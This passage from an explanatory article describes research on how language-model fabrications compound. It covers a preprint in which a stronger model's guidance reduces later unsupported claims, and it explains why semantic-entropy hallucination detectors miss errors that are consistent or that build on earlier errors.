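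To test whether risk causes later fabrications, Chakrabarti ran the stronger model alongside six smaller ones. Whenever the stronger model clearly favoured a token that the smaller one underrated, the program adjusted the smaller model's probabilities at or just after that point:

new p(x) ∝ p(x) × exp(−λ(δ(x) − μ)² + νδ(x))

Here μ is the average disagreement, λ reduces the variance, and ν keeps the average unchanged. The share of unsupported claims in the rest of the answer fell by 35% to 74%. For Qwen3-14B, it fell from 21.9% to 8.8%.

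This is good evidence that a stronger model's guidance can prevent many fabrications, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The Qwen3 and OLMo tests used only about 20 answers per model, and Chakrabarti picked the best setting for each model after seeing the results. The interval for Qwen3-4B spans drops of 2 to 31 percentage points. The method also uses the stronger model's knowledge to decide when to intervene and which tokens to make less likely, so Chakrabarti describes the result as a ceiling on what such a method could achieve.

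A second experiment made the adjustment only between two consecutive false claims and prevented 21% to 60% of the second false claims. Because it included only cases where the second claim had been false, it needed a comparison with new continuations generated without the adjustment, some of which might also have avoided the error. In Qwen3-8B's mixed answers, half of the claims that followed a false one were supported even without the adjustment, while the adjustment prevented only 33% to 39% of that model's second errors.

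There appears to be no independent replication of the preprint or published reply to it yet.

### What entropy-based detectors miss

Many hallucination detectors look for signs of uncertainty in a model's output. One common measure is semantic entropy, for which a program samples several answers, groups them by meaning and calculates

entropy = −Σ p log p

where p is the share of answers in each group. If a model gives 25 different birthdays in 25 attempts, the entropy is 3.2. If it gives the same wrong date every time, the entropy is zero and the detector finds nothing suspicious.

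Chakrabarti found that semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower for false claims that followed another false claim than for the first false claim in a run. The later false claims also outnumbered the first ones by nearly four to one. This suggests that detectors based on semantic entropy tend to miss errors that build on earlier ones, but the comparison leaves out true claims, so it does not show how well semantic entropy separates true claims from false ones.

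The scoring method could also produce low entropy by itself. It compared each claim with 25 new answers to the original prompt and recorded whether each answer supported the claim, contradicted it or did neither. If a claim elaborates on an invented detail, most new answers won't mention it and will be recorded as "neither". If all 25 are, the entropy is zero even though none of them supported the claim.

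*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) examines errors that a model repeats across samples and finds that all four types of detector tested struggle with them. As models grow, inconsistent errors become much rarer, while repeated errors stay about as common or increase. A larger model can therefore make fewer errors overall, but a larger share of them escapes detection. Different models often repeat different errors, and a detector that also used a second model's internal numbers caught considerably more of the repeated errors.
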